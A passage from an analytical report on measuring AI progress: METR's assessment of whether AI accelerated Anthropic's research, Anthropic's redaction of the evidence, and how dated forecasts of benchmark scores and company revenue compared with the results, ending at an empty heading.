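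Anthropic also had much more money to spend. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. The money could pay for more researchers, data and experiments as well as larger training runs, but METR's finding covers only training compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, so faster growth in experiment compute could steepen the AECI trend even if training compute kept growing at its old pace.

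According to Rodriguez's summary, METR thinks a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of these other inputs explains why it lasted. That is a reasonable argument against a single event as the cause, but it's weaker against inputs that grow faster every year. Readers also can't examine the records METR relied on.

### Late gains from reasoning training

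The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's gains from reasoning training came later than OpenAI's. The industry-wide trend steepened in 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. If Anthropic took another year to use the same methods fully, its trend would steepen in late 2025 even without help from AI systems doing research.

The smaller ratio for all developers fits this explanation, because the other companies would already have had their gains. OpenAI's recent pace on its internal version of the index also fits, because it is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's industry figure. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. However, a company may need longer than that to get most of the gains.

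An acceleration caused by catching up should be temporary, whereas one caused by AI research should persist or grow as the models improve. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that progress across the industry will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show no slowdown up to October 2026, but one year is too short to rule out a long catch-up.

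METR's account is compatible with this explanation. METR attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Another measure supports that order of events. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of research tasks Claude could mostly complete from a single high-level instruction rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The trend had steepened months before Claude led even 1% of the work, so any earlier contribution from AI must have come from assisting human researchers.

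### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7, somewhat below the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's threshold. The errors in the 1.9 and 80% estimates are large enough that the true factor could be above or below 2. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

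The evidence METR could publish on this point is weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

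Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how large that difference is. If AI really made all of an employee's work four times faster, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, because it also depends on compute. (The author considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely.) If the relation is a power law, then:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in work)^0.40

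A sixfold gain in productivity would then make progress about 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain about 2.7 times. This may be why METR calls the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. But if staff overestimate their gains by a factor of three, a reported twelvefold gain would make progress only 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but under standard economic assumptions Kwa infers that AI coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. By the power law above, doubling output would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write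 longer or less useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic attributed its largest single gain, the Mythos Preview jump, to human efforts but would not share details. METR may still be right about October, since the models had improved by then. But within about half a year, METR credited AI and the company credited people, and the public has not seen most of the evidence for either view.

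### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

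An independent reader with the full evidence might not have reached the same conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

McCandlish replied the same day. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he argues that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its safety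 policy.

His argument is strongest for research methods. It's much weaker for results alone, such as how many interviewees credited AI with a particular gain, because other companies could hardly copy them.

Inside access doesn't always require such heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. But that assessment covered a different question and required less detail about how the companies improve their models.

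### The company's earlier risk reports

METR had found problems with Anthropic's published evidence before. In February 2026, the company argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only source. It agreed because later tests supported the conclusion and no one had reported that the model had automated a major field.

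METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration short of full automation, which its November assessment later investigated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

For the August risk report, METR could compare the public version with a private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," Boston 25 News reports. In September, according to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the Haiku 5.5 card later gave 1.7. A forecaster relying on the public August report would have underestimated the rate of progress, and the September card would have provided only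 a lower bound.

### What would let others repeat the estimate

Inside access let METR check claims about past events. METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with internal records, add unreleased models and look for a change in compute growth. But the records can't show directly how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because no part of the company worked without AI to provide a comparison. The 80% figure would therefore remain a judgement even if Anthropic published everything.

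Access to AECI scores also isn't enough to determine how much the models have improved at less well-defined work. METR warns that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. But according to the translation on uncutnews.ch, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

To repeat the slope calculation, outsiders would need each model's score on every benchmark in the AECI, the harness used, and the date Anthropic finished the model. They could then rebuild the index without the internal tests and see whether the acceleration remains. Scores for unreleased models from before October 2025 would also help, because adding unreleased models only at the recent end of the trend line can steepen it.

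Checking the finding about compute would require only relative figures. Anthropic could set one 2024 model's training compute to 1 and report other models' training compute as multiples of it. It could publish compute for experiments in the same way. These figures would show how quickly Anthropic's compute has grown without revealing the size of any training run.

The claim that AI is responsible for the progress is harder to check. The R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure, is a start, and Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar measurements. But there is no standard method yet, and a company may use its own AI to rate AI-generated work. Naam argues that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how AI performs in real research.

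OpenAI has proposed another shared measure, perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity would show gains from pretraining without any benchmark, but it is as hard to compare between companies as loss is, and it would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

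METR may be able to publish more of its findings in future. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six can publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture. McCandlish describes this arrangement as separate from the November assessment, which METR carried out under the older, broader redaction terms.

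## How dated forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Even an honest back-test can make a method look better than it is, because the forecaster already knows the results or could look them up. A dated forecast avoids this problem because the forecaster publishes a number before anyone knows the result. Few such forecasts exist for benchmark scores, and the table lists the main ones whose dates have passed.

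Pimpale and colleagues used a formula to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. The other forecasts are all human judgements informed by trends. Paid forecasters made the earliest of these, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest, and the AI Futures Project included a forecast in its scenario *AI 2027*.

| Made | Method | Target | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
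| Aug–Sept 2021 | Paid forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Aug–Sept 2021 | Paid forecasters | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | about 11 points too low |
| July 2022 | Paid forecasters | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |
| Around end of 2024 | Survey median | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Around end of 2024 | Survey median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
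| Around end of 2024 | Survey median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Around end of 2024 | Survey median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Around end of 2024 | Survey median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| Early 2025 | Formula | SWE-bench Verified, Jan 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 points too high |
| Early 2025 | Formula | Cybench, Jan 2026 | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
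| Early 2025 | Formula | RE-Bench, Jan 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
| April 2025 | Scenario authors' judgement | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |

All three forecasts that were too high concern SWE-bench Verified. The other nine were too low, two of them by almost nothing.

### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Hypermind, a forecasting platform, recruited the forecasters, who competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

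Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that, on the day the first forecasts came due, Google published a model that scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. Models had reached roughly the score forecast for 2025 three years early. The MMLU forecast missed by less, but both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Scores on a video test rose somewhat faster than forecast, and scores on a test with images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly.

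Carelessness alone doesn't explain the forecasters' errors. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have let him capture the MMLU result and probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

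The forecasters had little trend to extrapolate, since the few models tested on MATH had all scored near the bottom of the scale. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Precedents like that would have justified a much wider forecast range, though not a prediction of 50.3% on MATH.

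Some forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with reasons, and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters.

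Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his forecast. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total, but the actual gain was 18 by his count. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He had also looked at overall trends, so his final forecast was slightly too high instead of too low.

The 69.6% result depended on the question's rules, and the choice of rules changed the answer by about as much as forecasts are often off. The same paper reported a score about 10 points higher, which didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. A few weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the question was meant for models without a calculator.

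### The 2022 tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

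| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster general progress makes all four more likely, so the misses are closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

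In the first round, the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Google's model had just scored 50.3%. They apparently hadn't taken that result into account, and they raised their forecasts in the second round. The experts may have done better partly because they heard about Google's result sooner.

Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about the price of hydrogen from renewable power and about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so neither group was biased against new technology in general. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

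AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on a test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results don't show that AI is better. Matching superforecasters would be a modest achievement on questions about AI benchmarks, because the superforecasters did worse than the experts on those questions.

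### The survey for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey asked about five benchmarks, including RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which were mentioned earlier. The other three were Cybench, which contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions; OSWorld, which contains simple computer-use tasks; and the original three tiers of FrontierMath, without the harder fourth tier.

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast well below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards gave one somewhat above it. Pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

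The starting score and the result also came from different testers, with OpenAI measuring the 24% and Epoch AI the 40.7%. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%, so progress over the year was about 22 points rather than the 17 points calculated from OpenAI's figure. A forecaster who correctly predicted a 22-point rise but added it to OpenAI's 24% would have answered 46% and missed by more than the median forecast did.

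The RE-Bench result is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the best scores thought possible on the seven tasks, probably because they hadn't considered that limit.

OSWorld changed during the year. Its makers revised most of the tasks in July and later edited a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first graded the forecast against a best score of 66.3% and later raised that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

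Fewer than two in five respondents gave a usable 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These are the shares of intervals that did:

| Question | Share containing the result |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Company revenue | 57.7% |

The average over the five benchmarks is 81%, which is almost perfect. However, everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the five questions provide only five tests, even with more than a hundred intervals for each. The OSWorld figure may also predate the corrected result.

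### The revenue miss

Forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, as many of their comments suggest, the error splits into two factors:

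result / forecast = (true start / stated start) × (true growth / forecast growth)

1.90 = 1.36 × 1.40

The old starting figure and the underestimated growth therefore contributed about equally. Actual growth was 4.8x, while many respondents expected 2x to 3x.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. The conventional view is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical use, and she thought she had done so herself in earlier years.

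### A formula and its back-test

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores, using 38 models' scores on six question-and-answer benchmarks. They then chose the method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and its benchmark score from that rating.

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the root-mean-square error for the frontier models in percentage points. This error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more.

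| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a general factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The general factor gave the smallest errors, but calculating it requires scores on many benchmarks. The team chose Elo ratings because nearly every frontier model has one. Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, but compute was slightly better for predicting scores directly.

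The back-test had an error of 9.5 points, but some of its test periods lasted only two months. The published forecasts were made about ten months ahead, for agent benchmarks that the back-test didn't include. On the two benchmarks scored in percentages, their root-mean-square error was 12.1 points, about a quarter larger than in the back-test, though two forecasts are too few to show whether that is typical.

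For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the comparison with results uses the team's forecasts for the best available harness (the paper's introduction rounds the SWE-bench forecast down to 85%). The team also forecast 54% and 55% for its own simple harness, but the record scores come from better harnesses, so they can't be used to test those forecasts.

For RE-Bench, the team had only data from simple harnesses and warned that this might make the forecast too low. The miss of 0.40 therefore reflects both faster progress and more effort put into the tests. The formula predicted a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, but models passed it at least a year earlier. That is still within the 95% interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033, so it is hard to prove wrong.

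The team also warned that reasoning models could make all three forecasts too low, since almost all the data came from earlier models. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench but not for SWE-bench Verified.

### AI 2027's own grading

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, and the year-end record was still about four points short of 85%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

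A pace of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The result depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors combined the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors trust these higher figures less because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which they consider less informative than direct measures of ability.

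Some of the inputs are also uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks either accurate or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve counts as the prediction.

The estimated speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025. They could only guess that no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

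OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors had expected fast progress in both benchmarks and revenue, and were too optimistic only about the benchmark.

### Why SWE-bench fell short and Cybench didn't

People who expected a high SWE-bench score gave three reasons: reasoning models are well suited to coding, companies work hard to raise this particular score, and o3 had already reached 71.7%, a level at which scores on many benchmarks are still rising quickly. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score stopped near 81%.

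Faulty tasks may explain some of the gap, but estimates of their number differ. OpenAI's later audit implied that scores might level off near 84% without contamination, in which case a model could have reached 88% only with contamination. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of tasks are faulty, which would allow scores well above 81%, and doubts that these tasks capped the score.

However, faulty tasks can lower a score even when it is below the maximum they allow. If models had solved 88% of the sound tasks, as the survey predicted for the whole benchmark, but 8% of all tasks were faulty and unsolvable, the measured score would be 81%. The formula predicted 87%, which a fault rate of 7% would also reduce to 81%. Its S-curve assumed a ceiling of 100%, so it made no allowance for faults. A fault rate within Epoch AI's range would therefore explain both misses.

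The explanation is incomplete because the older scores also included the faulty tasks, so a forecaster who started from o3's 71.7% had already accounted for some of their effect. Many respondents also expected saturation at around 90%. Faulty tasks could explain *AI 2027*'s miss only if more than 12% of the tasks were faulty, so *AI 2027* probably also forecast progress sooner than it came.

The Cybench forecasts had different problems. Some respondents ignored the trend and reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would make their models look dangerous. But Anthropic published the record score, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran, out of 40 in the benchmark.

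An outdated starting score probably affected the forecasts as well. The survey gave 35% as the starting score for Cybench, and nobody had published a Cybench result for o3. On OpenAI's own set of hacking tasks, o3 scored 58% and the earlier o1 scored 23%, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Forecasters who started from 35% were therefore extrapolating from the score of a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

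OSWorld's starting score, 24.5%, wasn't updated for o3 either, and that forecast was also too low. On SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, where respondents could see o3's scores, the forecasts were too high or about right. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, but the revenue question also gave an outdated starting figure, and its forecast was too low as well.

Respondents who expected the fastest progress scored well on one benchmark but lost points on others. Several AI Futures Project staff ranked near the top of the survey. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did especially well on Cybench, but their worst answers were overestimates on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

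### Comparison with simple baselines

The survey's respondents would have had larger errors on every benchmark if they had all made the easiest forecast, that the best scores known after o3's announcement would not change.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Error of the median forecast | Error of "no change" | Actual gain as a share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 106% |
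| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points | 48% |
| Cybench | 35% | 20 points | 47 points | 193% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points | 137% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points | 104% |

The last column compares gains in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, which uses the raw score. By this measure, scores rose at half the expected rate on SWE-bench Verified and almost twice the expected rate on Cybench. The errors in percentage points reflect only part of this difference because the SWE-bench score had less room to rise.

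On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. But a no-change forecast is easy to beat when scores are rising quickly, and it does best over short periods. For SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, it would have missed by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* missed by 10.5. In 2021, the paid forecasters came only about 6 points closer on MATH than a no-change forecast would have, although the score rose by 43.

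Extending the trend is a harder baseline to beat. Nobody seems to have published a simple trend line for all five survey questions in advance, but the formula covers three of them. It was slightly closer than the survey median on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but much further off on RE-Bench, so human judgement improved on the formula only on RE-Bench. The formula had the advantage of slightly later data.

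Forecasters on Metaculus did no better overall than those in the survey. In February 2025, their estimates were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and 52.3% for OSWorld. The average error on these three was about 15 points, compared with 13 for the survey. Only three or four people had answered each question, and the SWE-bench estimate had moved by 12 points in a week.

In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant was no more accurate over the 38 resolved questions than a forecast of no change or a simple trend extrapolation. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat the trend extrapolation. Both baselines benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done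 badly on the AI questions, because MATH scores had already risen by 19 points within a year.

### How much the record proves

The twelve forecasts in the first table cover only seven benchmarks, and nine of them concern 2025. If something unusual that year moved several scores together, it would affect all nine. If the correlation between their errors averaged 0.3, the nine forecasts would estimate the average error only as precisely as 2.6 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but forecasts of the same benchmark, such as the three for SWE-bench Verified, are obviously not independent.

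Most of the forecasts also looked ahead a year or less, while forecasters who try to date human-level AI extrapolate over several years. The few longer predictions did worse. After one year, the best MATH score had almost reached the level forecast for four years ahead, and the Olympiad result, which came about three years after the 2022 tournament, surprised almost everyone who took part. The institute's next group of questions from that tournament resolves in 2030.

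Forecasting next year's scores accurately is also weak evidence of being right about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to be better than humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

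The survey's respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing it on X or in the AI Digest newsletter. Half expected AI to be better than humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad results from AI above 10%. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. They forecast well, but economists or AI researchers in general may not do as well, and a different group might have given very different medians.

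Company reports affect both the forecasts and the results. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath came from OpenAI, and the Cybench result came from Anthropic. Some people also know a result before the public does. A participant in the 2022 tournament commented that he had skipped its MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months, but others with such knowledge might still submit a forecast.

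A fair comparison also needs each forecast as it stood on a fixed date, because Metaculus users can update their answers until a question closes. The page for its MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, shows a median forecast of 86.6% and a final result of 86.4%. If forecasters had already seen GPT-4's score of 86.4%, they only had to predict that nobody would beat it by much.

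Forecasters often grade their own predictions and may do so generously. The State of AI Report (2026), which ends each year with predictions for the next, has graded 69 of its own since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In the latest round, two of ten were hits and five were partial hits, the category that depends most on the grader's judgement. Most of the predictions concern events such as company deals and new laws, so the 48% hit rate isn't comparable with errors in forecasts of benchmark scores. The report found that its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction.

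A benchmark may also stop giving reliable measurements before a forecast comes due, as Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Because 24 hours is beyond the reliable range of METR's old suite, nobody can say how large the error is. Cotra had expected this problem and noted that METR would need new tasks, which would partly change what the horizon measures.

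Her forecast of 169 for the ECI should be easier to check, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. It's also close to the 169.5 that the trend alone would give, as the top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year.

In August, Cotra also reviewed ten predictions she had made about specific tasks, such as playing video games, making films and doing mathematics. She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and several verdicts were unclear. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

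## From benchmark trends to forecasts of real work and general AI

Even an exact forecast of a benchmark score can still lead to a wrong conclusion about real work. Benchmark tasks are usually short, self-contained and automatically graded, so the forecaster has to assume that performance on them indicates performance on work without those features. Outsiders had little data to test that assumption until the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI agents do the companies' own research tasks.

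### How benchmark tasks differ from work

In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR's researchers acknowledge that their tasks differ from real work. A program can score all the tasks, which restricts the form of the answer and reduces the need for judgement. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, they seldom have to use a limited resource sparingly, and few tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that in real workplaces one task often depends on others, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether someone has done the job well.

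The gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness can be very large. According to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

A gap between benchmarks and work affects a forecast much as a bias in scores does, changing the slope only if it grows. If agents can do benchmark tasks g times as long as the real tasks they can do, they reach any given length of real task later than the benchmark trend implies, by:

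delay = doubling time × log₂ g

If g is 8 and horizons double every four months, the delay is one year.

METR has also tested AI models on a task closer to open-ended research, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR estimated each 1% gain in speed took humans about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and companies have since released stronger models.

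### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses real requests that its research staff gave to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. The sample therefore leans towards work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do, even though the tasks are real.

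The November edition of *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures don't continue the September series, because OpenAI changed its method.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines success rates from OpenAI's report with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

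| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Between August and October, agents' success rates in broader categories were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

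Researchers choose what to delegate, so these rates depend on their choices as well as the agents' ability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Such changes can make progress look smaller or larger than it is. In an invented example, an agent solves 70% of easy three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each, so its success rate is 45%. A better model solves 80% and 30%, but researchers now give it two hard tasks for every easy one. The success rate rises only to 47%, although the model improved by 10 points on both kinds. If the model had stayed the same and researchers had learned to give it four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate would have risen to 60%.

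Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and adds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. In a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's 217-page report meant.

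*Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* (iDNES.cz), citing Bloomberg, reports that some Google employees also doubt that Argon is as capable as its strong benchmark results suggest, particularly at building websites and apps. Others think it has caught up with its rivals. These are staff opinions, but they concern ordinary use of the model whose scores Google advertises.

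### Naam's comparison

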